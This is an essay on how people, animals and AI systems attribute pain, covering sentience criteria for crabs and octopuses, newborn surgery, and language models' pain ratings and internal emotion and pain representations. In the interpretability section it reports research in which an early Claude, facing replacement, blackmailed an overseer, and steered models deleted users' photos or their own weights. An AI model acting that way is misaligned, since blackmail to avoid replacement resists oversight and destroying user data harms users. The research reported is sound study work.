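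When the experimenters disturbed the hand area of the viewers' somatosensory cortex with magnetic pulses, donations followed the woman's pain less closely, but only for the films of her hand. In another experiment, they applied a weak electric current to the same area, and people became worse at judging how much pain she was in. Here the interference affected attribution itself, and it made judgements less accurate, not just lower. Barlassina's account of disgust would also lead one to expect interference to affect one kind of cue and spare another, but in that account the face is affected and the event is spared.

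The hand area does more than register pain, which may reconcile this with the gel experiments, in which a numb hand made no difference. Riečanský and Lamm (2019), in *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, note that the area also responds when people see harmless touches and ordinary actions. They doubt that its activity copies the other person's pain, and think that the sensory and motor responses to someone else's injury belong mainly to a system for protecting one's own body.

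Gallo's viewers had to judge from how the woman's hand moved after the slap. They may have used the hand area to work out how sharply she jerked it away, and inferred from that how much it hurt. This would involve simulating her movement, because it reuses a system for sensing one's own movement, but it wouldn't require simulating her pain. It would also explain why a numbing gel made no difference, since someone whose hand no longer hurts can still feel it move.

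## Pain in crabs, octopuses and newborn infants

Gallo's viewers had hands and could see the woman jerk hers away. A crab has no facial expressions, doesn't cry out, and has an external skeleton, so someone who sees a fisherman pull off its claw has little to resonate with. If she winces anyway, she can't assume that her response resembles anything in the crab.

Her response may also mislead her. A severed octopus arm pulls away from a pinch or from acid, but not from a gentle touch. Many people would flinch at the sight, although the arm is no longer attached to a brain. To judge whether such animals feel pain, people have to reason explicitly from evidence. Birch, Burn and colleagues did this for the British government in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), drawing on more than 300 studies of cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid,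 and decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps.

### Eight criteria

Birch and colleagues ask whether these animals are sentient, meaning that they have feelings, and focus on pain and other unpleasant feelings. They distinguish pain from nociception, the nervous system's detection of things that damage or could damage the body. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away by reflex before it hurts, so pulling away is weak evidence that an animal feels pain.

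When studying other mammals, researchers can rely on similarities between their brains and ours. All mammals have a neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that scientists link most closely to experience in humans, and birds have something fairly similar. But more than 500 million years of evolution separate humans from crabs and octopuses, whose brains follow a different plan. Birch and colleagues conclude that the evidence for these animals has to come partly from behaviour. They don't infer from the difference in brains that crabs and octopuses feel nothing. Octopuses can see, for example, even though their eyes are built very differently from ours.

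Their list revises a 1991 list by a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics. One of the old criteria was that an animal's response be "functionally similar" to a human's, which a reflex could satisfy. Another was that the animal have opioid receptors, although other animals might dampen pain with different chemicals. The table gives the new criteria and the verdicts for true crabs, which include shore crabs and edible crabs.

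| Criterion | Confidence that true crabs meet it |
|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors, which are receptors for harmful stimuli | High |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Low |
| 4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals change responses to harm in a way that fits pain | Very high |
| 5. Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward | Low |
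| 6. Flexible protection of the part that is injured | Very high |
| 7. Learning to link harm with something neutral, or learning new ways to avoid it | High |
| 8. Valuing a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured | Very low |

Low confidence that crabs meet a criterion means there is little good evidence either way, not that they probably fail it. High or very high confidence on at least seven criteria counts as very strong evidence of sentience, on five or six as strong evidence, and on three or four as substantial evidence. Laboratory rats would meet all eight, while jellyfish and sea anemones don't convincingly meet any.

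### The experiments on crabs

Experiments on crabs provide evidence on criterion 6. When researchers injected formalin into one claw of shore crabs, the crabs rubbed it with the other claw far more than crabs given salt water did. Over the next three minutes, they put the uninjured claw on the ground about four times as often as the injured one. Other crabs scratched at their mouths when researchers put acid there. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) found that crabs with acid in a leg rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some cast it off.

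Some evidence for criterion 7 comes from Hector Maldonado's laboratory in Buenos Aires, which gave crabs electric shocks in a light chamber. A day later, they were slower to enter the light chamber than crabs that had received the same shocks in a dark one, so stress alone can't explain the delay. Magee and Elwood found weaker evidence when they tested shore crabs with two shelters, one of which gave shocks. Given a free choice afterwards, 36 of 66 crabs went to the safe shelter, about as many as would be expected by chance. Birch and colleagues reply that this task was harder. They may be right, but this reasoning gives a failure less weight than a success.

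The confidence level for criterion 4 looks too high. Maldonado's group found that morphine made crabs react less defensively to shocks and that an opioid blocker cancelled the effect. But in another laboratory, morphine left shore crabs limp. Birch and colleagues accept that the opioid results could reflect less pain or just less responsiveness. They can still have very high confidence because the criterion requires only effects "consistent with" pain, and because serotonin and an antidepressant also change how crabs respond to threats.

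Since then, the evidence that morphine works as a painkiller in crustaceans has weakened. It didn't reduce the rubbing or leg-holding in Barr and Elwood's experiment, and *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, a 2025 review, concludes that it doesn't seem to work. Without criterion 4, true crabs would meet four criteria, and the evidence for them would drop from strong to substantial.

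The case for criterion 1 has become stronger since 2021, when it rested on crabs' genes and on the nociceptors of related animals. *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean* (2024) reported electrical recordings from live shore crabs, in which 32 areas of the body responded to a harmful chemical.

The best-known work on trade-offs used hermit crabs, which are not true crabs. Appel and Elwood fitted wires inside their shells and raised the voltage until the crabs left. On average, crabs left a preferred kind of shell at 17.7 volts and a less preferred kind at 15.0 volts. This is rather weak evidence, though the experiment is persuasive to read about because an observer can easily imagine putting up with shocks to keep a good house. The difference was only just significant on a lenient test (p = 0.047) and not significant on the usual one (p = 0.093). The wires may also have pressed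 closer to the crab's abdomen in the less preferred shell. In a later experiment, crabs that smelled a predator were more likely to stay in their shells through the shocks, but so were crabs that smelled mussels, which they might have eaten.

### An octopus that prefers the anaesthetic

Octopuses meet every criterion except the one about trade-offs. They are the only animals in the review to meet criterion 8, which Birch and colleagues find particularly compelling, and the evidence that they meet it comes from a single experiment.

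Robyn Crook let pygmy octopuses choose between three chambers and noted which one each preferred. She injected acetic acid into one arm of eight octopuses and then confined them in their preferred chamber. These octopuses groomed the spot with their beaks, stripping off some of the skin, and afterwards avoided the chamber. Seven octopuses injected with salt water didn't avoid it. When Crook gave injured octopuses lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in a different chamber, they came to prefer that one. Uninjured octopuses didn't, so lidocaine wasn't attractive on its own. The drug also blocked the nerve signals travelling from the arm towards the brain.

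*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) repeats an objection that Alexandra Schnell, who co-wrote the 2021 review, has made with other colleagues. Crook had no group that received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. Those octopuses might also have preferred the second chamber, simply because it wasn't where the arm had started to hurt. The silenced nerve signals make relief the more likely explanation. Adding the missing group would settle the matter, but it would mean leaving some injured octopuses untreated. In an update of the 2021 review, Schnell and colleagues still find that octopuses meet seven of the eight criteria, compared with four for squid and cuttlefish and one for nautiluses.

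Learning from shocks is harder to interpret. According to *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018), octopuses learn within a few trials to reject an object that comes with a mild shock, and many researchers take this as a sign of conscious pain. After surgeons remove the upper part of the brain, octopuses keep accepting the object despite the shocks. This doesn't show that the upper part produces pain, because an animal that can't learn from a shock may still feel it. The learning may not require conscious pain either, since people form some simple associations without being conscious of them.

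### From a list of criteria to a law

Meeting five criteria is weaker evidence of pain than five independent findings would be if the criteria overlap. In her foreword to the review, Nicola Clayton wonders whether animals that meet one criterion tend to meet certain others, such as the two about painkillers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out 10% confident that crabs feel pain, and that an animal that feels pain is twice as likely to meet each criterion as one that doesn't. Meeting five independent criteria would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the reader's confidence to 78%. If the five overlap so much that they count as only two, the reader's confidence rises to 31%. Birch and colleagues decline to give the criteria numerical weights because the numbers would be partly arbitrary, so their grades are a rule of thumb.

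They nevertheless recommended that British law should treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, including nautiluses and some shrimps that hardly anyone has studied. They point out that the law already protects every mammal, although much of the evidence of mammalian sentience comes from rats.

On 19 November 2021, the day LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) announced the findings, the government proposed adding cephalopods and decapods to the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill*. The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines an animal as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod or any decapod. As UFAW's *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law* (2022) explains, the Act creates a committee that asks whether the government has properly considered how its policies affect animals' welfare. The Act doesn't ban any way of treating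 animals. Birch and colleagues had also wanted bans on pulling off crabs' claws and on boiling crabs alive where a more humane method exists. The headline of the campaign group Surge's article, *UK declares shellfish sentient but with “no direct impact” on industry*, quotes a minister's assurance.

*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* says that many experiments fit the idea that crustaceans feel pain, but that none proves it and we may never know for certain. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* applies a different list of 17 criteria and finds that decapods meet all 14 that researchers have tested. The other three concern relief from pain, such as whether an animal will accept a disadvantage to get a painkiller. In 2023, *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* still found no evidence that crustaceans or insects prefer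 painkillers. Running an experiment like Crook's on crabs would therefore be more informative than showing again that they rub a sore leg.

### Surgery on newborn babies

An observer can empathise far more easily with a newborn baby than with a crab, because the baby screams and her face crumples in a way any adult recognises. Yet as recently as the 1980s, doctors often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report on newborns who had surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart. In 77% of cases, the doctors gave a muscle relaxant alone or with only nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic.

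Many doctors believed that newborns' nervous systems were too immature for pain. According to *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain*, they took babies' responses to be muscle reflexes. Birch and colleagues draw much the same distinction between reflex and pain for crabs. The distinction is sound, but the doctors were wrong to think that newborns' responses were only reflexes.

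*Psychosocial and Neurobiological Vulnerabilities of the Hospitalized Preterm Infant* reports that the nerve pathways for pain work by 22 to 24 weeks of gestation, and that the cortex responds to harmful stimuli by 25 weeks. The system that dampens pain signals matures later, so newborns may be more sensitive to pain than adults, although doctors took their immaturity as a reason to expect less pain.

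A 1987 study by Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues did much to change medical opinion. They compared 16 premature babies who had the operation on the blood vessel under nitrous oxide, some with the strong opioid fentanyl and some without. Those who got no fentanyl had higher levels of adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol for up to 24 hours after surgery. They also needed more help with breathing and had more complications.

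Stress hormones don't prove that a baby felt anything, since a body might release them in response to surgery without any feeling. Like the crab experiments, the trial produced evidence consistent with pain. But the babies who received fentanyl also recovered better, which gave doctors a reason to use it whatever they believed about pain.

Doctors withheld pain relief from newborns partly because they feared the drugs, and not only because a wrong theory overruled a correct response. *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, says that many clinicians in the 1980s cited the dangers of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. *Frontiers in Pain Research* mentions both beliefs, that newborns felt no pain and that anaesthetics would poison their hearts. A doctor who believed that a procedure would hurt a baby, but that the drug might kill her, had attributed pain correctly. The belief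 that newborns felt no pain and the fear of the drugs probably supported each other, because a drug's risks seem less worth taking if the patient doesn't need it.

Because the muscle relaxant kept the baby from screaming or grimacing, the surgeon had almost nothing to resonate with during the operation. Doctors who carried out painful procedures on babies who could still cry are a clearer case of the theory overriding what observers could see. Even in their case, we can't tell whether the theory suppressed resonance or only overrode the everyday rule that a screaming baby is usually in pain. Either way, an explicit theory can lead people to reject an ordinary judgement that happens to be right, and an observer who relies on the theory alone has nothing else to show her that it is wrong.

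Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, considers personal stories as important as research in correcting the neglect of newborns' pain, especially the story of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. His mother, Jill, made the case known. *Personal perspectives*, a researcher's history of the field, describes how she and Kenneth Craig adapted a method for coding adults' facial expressions of pain to newborns. An observer using the method looks for particular facial movements and doesn't need to feel anything herself.

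### Analogy with human pain

A simulationist can reply that criteria like those for crabs rely on earlier simulation, even though they look like pure theory. On this view, researchers first worked out from their own case what pain makes a creature do, listed the results, and then compared animals with the list. People nurse their wounds and want anaesthetics when they are hurt, so researchers check whether crabs and octopuses do the same.

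The reply is right that the criteria come from human pain. The 1991 list refers explicitly to "stimuli that would be painful for a human". Birch and colleagues drop that wording but also start from human pain, and they check that their criteria fit rats. Hardly anyone doubts that rats are sentient, because their brains resemble ours.

But an observer can use human pain as evidence without simulating it. Someone born unable to feel pain could write the same list of criteria from what other people say and do, just as Danziger's patients knew how much it hurts to have a tooth drilled. The criteria also correct mistakes an observer would make by imagining herself in the animal's place. The recoil of a severed octopus arm looks much like pain but counts for little under the criteria. Someone who imagines lying on crushed ice or having chilli in her mouth would probably expect a crab to suffer,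 but *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* finds no evidence that crustaceans respond to cold or to capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot.

The simulationist has a better point about the last step of the inference. Only people can report that they are in pain, so we can check that these kinds of behaviour go with a feeling only in people. Extending the link to crabs means generalising from one species to a very distant one. A theory-theorist can accept this, but she must then admit that the inference gets weaker as the animal gets less like us, and that her list could miss a kind of pain with few human signs.

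An injured squid doesn't tend its wound, even when its arms can reach it. Nerves on both sides of its body become more sensitive, and for a day or two it flees earlier from threats. This might be a reflex-like state of alertness without any feeling, or a pain that the squid doesn't feel in any particular place. Criterion 6 would miss such a pain because it tests whether an animal knows where it is hurt. It would also miss pain in a newborn baby, who can't nurse a sore heel and whose pain seems more diffuse than an adult's.

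## Language models that judge how much something hurts

Unlike most people who use a list of criteria to decide whether a crab feels pain, a language model may never have been in pain itself. It is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, first on an enormous amount of human writing and then on examples of how a helpful assistant should reply. If you tell one that a car door has just closed on a man's finger, it will probably reply that he is in severe pain, though the model has no fingers or nerves. It is a little like people born unable to feel pain, who learn what hurts from what others say, although those people have bodies and have felt misery.

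### How models' ratings compare with people's

Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain*, tested whether a model could rate pain from what patients write. Forty-three people with fibromyalgia, an illness that causes chronic pain, described their pain in Spanish, and a psychologist and a physiotherapist rated the severity in each text from 0 to 10. In April 2024, the researchers gave the same texts to OpenAI's GPT-4, ten times each. Its severity ratings typically differed from the experts' by 1.2 points. They were slightly higher than the experts' ratings, although the prompt had warned against inflated scores, and varied less from patient to patient.

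Amidei and colleagues also report a weighted agreement above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if disagreements are weighted by their square, as is common, a model that is wrong by two points every time still scores 1 − 2²/10², or 0.96. Some patients also made the task easy. GPT-4 rated one patient's pain 4, explaining that it had once been 8 or 9 but was now 3 or 4, which seems to be what the patient had written.

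Models can also rate pain from images. *AI-Driven vision large language framework for pediatric pain assessment* describes a system for children who are having a needle put into a vein. The version built on ChatGPT agreed with the expert consensus in 86.4% of cases, not significantly different from the 84.7% for senior pain specialists. The system also scores individual signs, and was right about the child's face 89% of the time and about crying 99%. CPANN, an earlier machine-learning model, came within 1.7 percentage points of the system overall, so most of this performance may not require a language model's wide knowledge of people.

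In both cases the experts set the standard, and nobody knows how close they were to what the patients felt. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), two experts read 187 interviews with people who had responded to the World Trade Center attack and estimated how severe their post-traumatic stress was. The experts agreed with each other almost perfectly, but their estimates correlated only 0.44 with what the responders themselves reported. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the responders' reports significantly better. A model may therefore agree with experts about pain because it repeats their mistakes, or disagree because it is closer to what the patient feels.

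The results for other feelings are mixed. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) report favourable results in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, while *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports a failure. Results can also depend on how researchers read a model's answer. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models with four psychology experts who had rated 2,500 computer-generated faces for the intensity of 40 emotions. The experts agreed little on most of the emotions. The models' agreement with the experts was lower than the experts' agreement with one another under one way of reading the models' answers, and higher under another.

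Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, asked models how people would feel looking at various pictures. The best models' ratings correlated above 0.75 with people's, but these models overestimated how strong the reactions would be. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with the fibromyalgia texts, whereas Danziger's patients gave filmed accidents lower ratings than other people did. One possible reason for the models' error is that people write about pain mostly when it is bad, so minor falls that people soon forget are rare in the text models learn from.

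A model can also score well without rating things the way people do. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), models without senses rated how strongly words relate to sight, touch, taste and other senses. GPT-4 was over 90% accurate on one measure, but its pattern of ratings across the senses differed more from people's patterns than those differed from one another.

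### Beliefs in stories and in games

Researchers have tested models' understanding of beliefs much more thoroughly than their understanding of pain. In a typical test, a woman puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the model has to predict where she will look for it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review the early results in *Understanding Large Language Models*. By 2024 GPT-4 did as well as people on such stories, though it might have memorised them from its training text. On 40 newly written stories, it did about as well as six-year-olds.

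Small changes could undo this. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the older model GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to her. Later researchers found that many such errors went away when they stated that she could see what was inside, so the model's trouble was more with inferring what a transparent bag reveals than with reasoning about beliefs. A model could misjudge pain in the same way, for instance by correctly linking crushed fingers to pain but failing to infer that a thick rubber seal on the door would have softened the blow.

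Models that correctly answer questions about what people believe may still fail to act on those beliefs. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) ran 200 simulated scenes with GPT-4o-mini, a small model. In one scene, a character asks another "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. This is a request if the speaker doesn't know about the handle. If both characters know, and each knows that the other does, it is a literal question about whether the window still opens. The model often chose actions that didn't fit what the characters believed.

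Training on such tasks doesn't necessarily help. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained another small model on stories about what one character thinks that another thinks. Its accuracy on stories of the same kind rose from 44% to 83%. But it did better on four layers of belief (94%) than on one (73%), although four layers should be harder to follow, which suggests that it had found a pattern in how the stories were made. On stories from a different source it scored 60%, about the same as before training.

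Those models were already weak when the researchers tested them, and stronger ones do better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of various models in games against an adaptive opponent. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in a game where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. It outperformed people at a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent's sophistication changed.

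Success in these games doesn't show how a player succeeded. When Sohail and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Players that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so Gemini may have gained by becoming less predictable rather than by understanding its opponent.

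When a model attributes beliefs to a character, it could well be simulating in Heal's sense, since it can reason from the character's premises with whatever process it uses to reason from a user's. SimToM, a prompting method that Sarangi and Salam mention, is inspired by simulation theory and has the model adopt the character's perspective before it answers. But this method relies only on reasoning, which models have in some form. To simulate the pain of a crushed finger in the same way, a model would need something that functions as a pain system.

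### Whether a model has anything to reuse

If simulating pain means reusing one's own pain mechanism, a system that has never been in pain has no such mechanism to reuse. It can't be simulating pain in this sense when it rates how much a crushed finger hurts.

The obvious alternative is that the model uses a theory. Its training has left it with much tacit information about what hurts, how much, and how people behave when it does. This information can count as a theory without being stored as a list of laws, since theory-theorists don't claim that people store theirs that way either. The model resembles the child scientist, except that it has no injuries of its own to learn from and has to rely on other people's descriptions.

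But a language model also writes an assistant's words, and the assistant sometimes behaves as though it had feelings. If the model uses the same internal features for the assistant's distress as for anyone else's, a simulationist may have some basis for arguing that the model attributes pain by simulation.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. A model's internal activity at each point in a text is a long list of numbers. They had Claude write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, averaged its activity for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result for each emotion is an "emotion vector", a direction in which activity moves when that emotion is relevant.

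The vectors respond to the speaker's situation and not only to the feelings he expresses. In one example, a user writes that he feels great because he has just taken Tylenol (paracetamol) and his pain has gone. The vector for "terrified" is more active when the dose is 8,000 milligrams than when it is 1,000, although he is just as cheerful.

These vectors also affect what the assistant does. In one test, the assistant finds out that a new system is about to replace it and that the man in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude blackmailed him 22% of the time. When the researchers strengthened the vector for "desperate", which they had found in stories about invented characters, the rate rose to 72%, and when they weakened it, the rate fell to zero.

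This is sharing, but it seems to run in the opposite direction from simulation. Simulationists think people start with their own pain and reuse the same mechanism for other people's. A language model first learns to predict what all kinds of characters say and do, and developers then add the assistant as one more character. If the vectors come from the first stage, the model is applying to the assistant what it learned about other characters.

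Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for those of the other party. Neither set was reserved for the assistant, since both worked the same way whether the speakers were a user and Claude or two people called Person 1 and Person 2. The researchers also found no activity that tracks the assistant's mood throughout a conversation, though the model might store it in some less visible way.

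When users described various troubles and joys, the vector for "loving" became more active just before the assistant replied, whatever the user seemed to feel. This is more like the nurse's sympathy than the mother's empathetic pain in the scene with the baby's injection, and it needn't involve any feeling.

### A direction for pain

Sofroniew and colleagues focused on emotions rather than bodily discomfort. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 models whose internal workings researchers can examine. They used 200 short descriptions of situations, each followed by "I feel:". Half described pain. They counted grief, humiliation, moral injury and repeated failure as pain, along with bodily injuries. The other half described fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other states that might be confused with pain. The difference between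 a model's average activity for the two halves gave its "pain direction".

In every model, pain sentences scored higher along this direction than the others. Sentences about injuries that don't hurt because the person is numb scored well below pain sentences but above everything else, and the models were still about 50 times more likely to complete them with "pain" than they were for an ordinary sentence. The models mostly, but not entirely, accounted for the numbness, as might a passer-by who knows that the stranger's hand is numb.

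Tagliabue and colleagues then wrote conversations in which either someone harms the model or a user suffers. The pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering. The directions for fear and negative emotion did the reverse. This is evidence against mirroring in these models, because a mirror mechanism should respond to both.

The separation between self and other may be less clean than that. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, repeated some of the measurements and found support for this pattern in some early and middle layers but the opposite pattern in late layers. Tagliabue and colleagues had already found that sentences about someone else's pain were still clearly separated from painless ones along the pain direction, though less strongly than first-person sentences were.

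"First person" here could mean the speaker in the text or the model itself. In "The knife slices into my finger", the finger belongs to the speaker, not the model. The models may represent the current speaker's pain more strongly than other people's, as Claude does with emotions, without representing any pain as their own. The pain direction was also as clear in models trained only to predict text as in those trained further as assistants, so it can't have begun as a representation of the assistant's pain.

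It is also doubtful that the direction functions like pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues strengthened it, some models chose to delete a user's photographs or their own weights (the numbers that make up the model), even when they gained nothing by it. The researchers think this looks more like a breakdown in avoiding harm than an attempt to escape an unpleasant state. Ferrara found that the direction made models write words like "guilty" and "worthless", but they wrote no words for physical pain in 160 attempts.

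*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that features representing the concept of an emotion will influence what a model writes because the model uses them to predict text, so this influence doesn't show that the emotion belongs to the system itself. To show that, researchers would need to find something that follows the system's own history and isn't fully explained by human writing about emotions. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports emotion features that influence output even in a model with 124 million parameters, which is very small by present standards.

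Goldman's account also requires the observer to recognise her own state before she attributes it to someone else. Ferrara tested something close to this by strengthening the pain direction in models and asking them what had changed. One model with 32 billion parameters never named pain in 2,880 trials, even though a simple classifier could identify the state almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. Smaller models learned to report the state after special training. Without that training, the models don't seem to have anything like the self-recognition Goldman describes, or at least none that affects their answers.

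### An experiment that could show reuse

Researchers can adjust a model's internal states far more precisely than they can numb a person, so they could test reuse more directly than Rütgen's group did. They would first look for a state that might be the model's own pain. It should arise when something damages or obstructs the assistant, in conversations that don't mention pain, and it should make the assistant avoid the cause later. They would then weaken or strengthen this state while the model rated people's injuries.

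| What the researchers do | If the model reuses its own state | If it applies a learned theory |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the assistant's own pain-like state | Ratings of other people's pain fall, most of all when the signs are faint | No change |
| Strengthen that state | The model overrates painless injections, as Lamm's participants did | No change |
| Weaken its representation of other people's pain | The assistant also reacts less to harm aimed at itself | Only judgements of other people get worse |

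Ferrara did something like the second of these, asking models to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage, supposedly by someone else, while the pain direction was active. At high strengths, the models named pain in the passage nearly as often as in themselves. This looks like an egocentric error, but it would also happen if the direction simply made models more likely to use words about pain in any answer. A better test would ask for pain ratings from 0 to 10 and check that the model didn't also overrate unrelated quantities, such as the weight of a suitcase.

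Other controls would help, such as Ferrara's comparison of the pain direction with random directions that disrupted the output equally. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) rebuilds the direction from static word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to occur together. If the rebuilt direction predicted a model's pain ratings just as well, researchers would have little reason to call the original a state of the model.

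Even a clear positive result would have a rival explanation, which is that the model might apply a single concept of pain to the assistant and to everyone else. Weakening that concept would then affect how the model attributes pain to both. To rule this out, researchers could check that the model can still explain what pain is and still ranks a dentist's drill as more painful than a mosquito bite.

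The most convincing experiment would control what the model learns and when. Researchers would first train it on text with all descriptions of pain removed. Then they would use trial-and-error training to give it a state that arises when it is damaged, is hard for it to ignore, and teaches it to avoid the cause. They would then show it another system with similar damage. The model would be reusing its own state if it used that state to predict the other system's behavior without further training, but it would be learning a theory if it first had to see many examples of damaged systems.

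Removing every trace of pain from the training text would be very hard, since pain turns up in novels, recipes and football reports. There is also an ethical objection, because an experiment designed to give a system something that works like pain might cause it real pain.

### What depends on whether models feel anything

The accuracy results don't depend on whether models have feelings. GPT-4's ratings of the fibromyalgia texts would be just as close to the experts' either way, and a doctor can decide whether to use them without settling the question. Whether two representations overlap, and whether weakening one of them changes a rating, also don't depend on whether models have feelings.

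If language models feel something like pain, they are not a counterexample to the claim that an observer must have felt pain to judge it. If they feel nothing, they are a clearer counterexample than Danziger's patients, who had known grief and whose insulas responded to pictures of injuries. But the models' knowledge still comes from text written by people who had been hurt. They would therefore show that an observer can judge pain without having felt it, but not that anyone could have worked out what hurts in a world without pain.

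Whether a model could simulate pain depends partly on what pain is. If pain has to be an unpleasant experience, as in the standard definition, a model without experiences can't reuse a pain mechanism, however its internal features are arranged. If a state counts as pain because of its causes and effects, a model could reuse a pain mechanism without feeling anything, and the experiments above would test whether it does.

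Asking language models whether they feel pain won't settle the question. Their training data includes many descriptions of pain, so a model that says yes might be repeating what people have written. A denial is also poor evidence that a model feels nothing, because developers often train models to deny having feelings. Ferrara used a version of one model without this trained denial, and it still didn't report the injected state.

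Some philosophers would object that only a conscious being can judge anything. On that view, a model that rates the stranger's pain at 8 out of 10 isn't attributing pain, and attribution happens only when a person reads the number and believes it.

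## How a superintelligence would most plausibly model suffering

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody can test how one would judge pain, and much would depend on how its designers built it. But the case is useful because we can suppose that the system has read everything and makes no careless mistakes, then ask whether it would still lack anything.

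Suppose such a system advises a hospital and an aquarium on pain relief. It has to judge the pain of the man with the crushed finger, a premature baby who has just had a heel prick, and an octopus with acid in one arm.

### Three routes to a judgement

The system could use a theory learned from medical records, experiments and people's written accounts of being hurt. The theory would include how much crushed fingers usually hurt, how premature babies respond to a heel prick, and what an injured octopus will do to get a local anaesthetic. Current language models already seem to rate people's pain in roughly this way, though with far less knowledge.

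A superintelligence could also reuse its own affective machinery. It would need states that work somewhat like our pain, arising when something damages it and making it try to stop the damage. To model the pain of a man caught in a closing door, it would run this machinery as though the door had closed on part of itself, then attribute the result to him.

A superintelligence could instead build a detailed model of the man's brain. It would scan the brain, or work out its structure from other evidence, and calculate what his neurons do after the door closes.

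Engineers would call that calculation a simulation, but it isn't one in the sense of reuse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lisa is looking at a yellow banana, and I picture one by reusing the visual system I normally see with. Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner pictures one too, but by reasoning from detailed knowledge of how vision works. Her image may be just like mine, but on the reuse definition only mine simulates Lisa's experience, because Rosanna didn't use her visual system to produce hers.

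A superintelligence that calculates the activity of the man's brain is doing what Rosanna does. It reasons from a great deal of information about neurons, using general-purpose computing power, and needs no pain system of its own.

Some simulationists might still call this simulation. Heal thinks that a separate mechanism can simulate another if it works on the same principles, and a good model of a brain works on the brain's principles. The case is borderline if the superintelligence is itself a software copy of a human brain and runs the man's brain on the same software. But the disagreement is about the word "simulation", since the brain model still depends on information about the sufferer, whereas reuse depends on the judge being like the sufferer.

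The model also doesn't produce a judgement by itself. It gives the system a huge record of which neurons fire and when, but the system still has to identify some of that activity as pain. It could use a theory to do so, for instance that activity of this kind makes people shout and ask for morphine. This step matters because even if a flawless model of an octopus's nervous system predicted every movement of its arms and beak, someone who doubted that octopuses feel anything could accept all those predictions and still doubt it.

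### What each route needs

People can simulate one another without a theory because they are alike, which was the reply to Dennett's example of the suspension bridge. A superintelligence might not be much like any of its patients. If it started from what a small puncture in its casing does to it, it would probably conclude that the heel prick didn't hurt the baby. It would have to correct for the baby's skin, nerves and age, and then make quite different corrections for the octopus. Its conclusions would then depend mostly on the theory it used to make those corrections.

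The main argument for reuse is economy. It saves storing a theory, and evolution tends to find new uses for old mechanisms because new ones take more resources to build and maintain. Economy matters less for a superintelligence, which would need to know a great deal about injuries and drugs just to advise a hospital and could easily store more.

Reuse becomes much more plausible if the designers start from a human brain. In a brain emulation, software reproduces the structure and activity of a particular brain, perhaps after a scan of its neurons and their connections. A good enough copy includes whatever that person used to feel pain and to wince at other people's. An emulation could judge the man's finger as the passer-by does, but faster. It would also tend to make her egocentric errors, and it would start with no better basis than she has for judging an octopus's pain.

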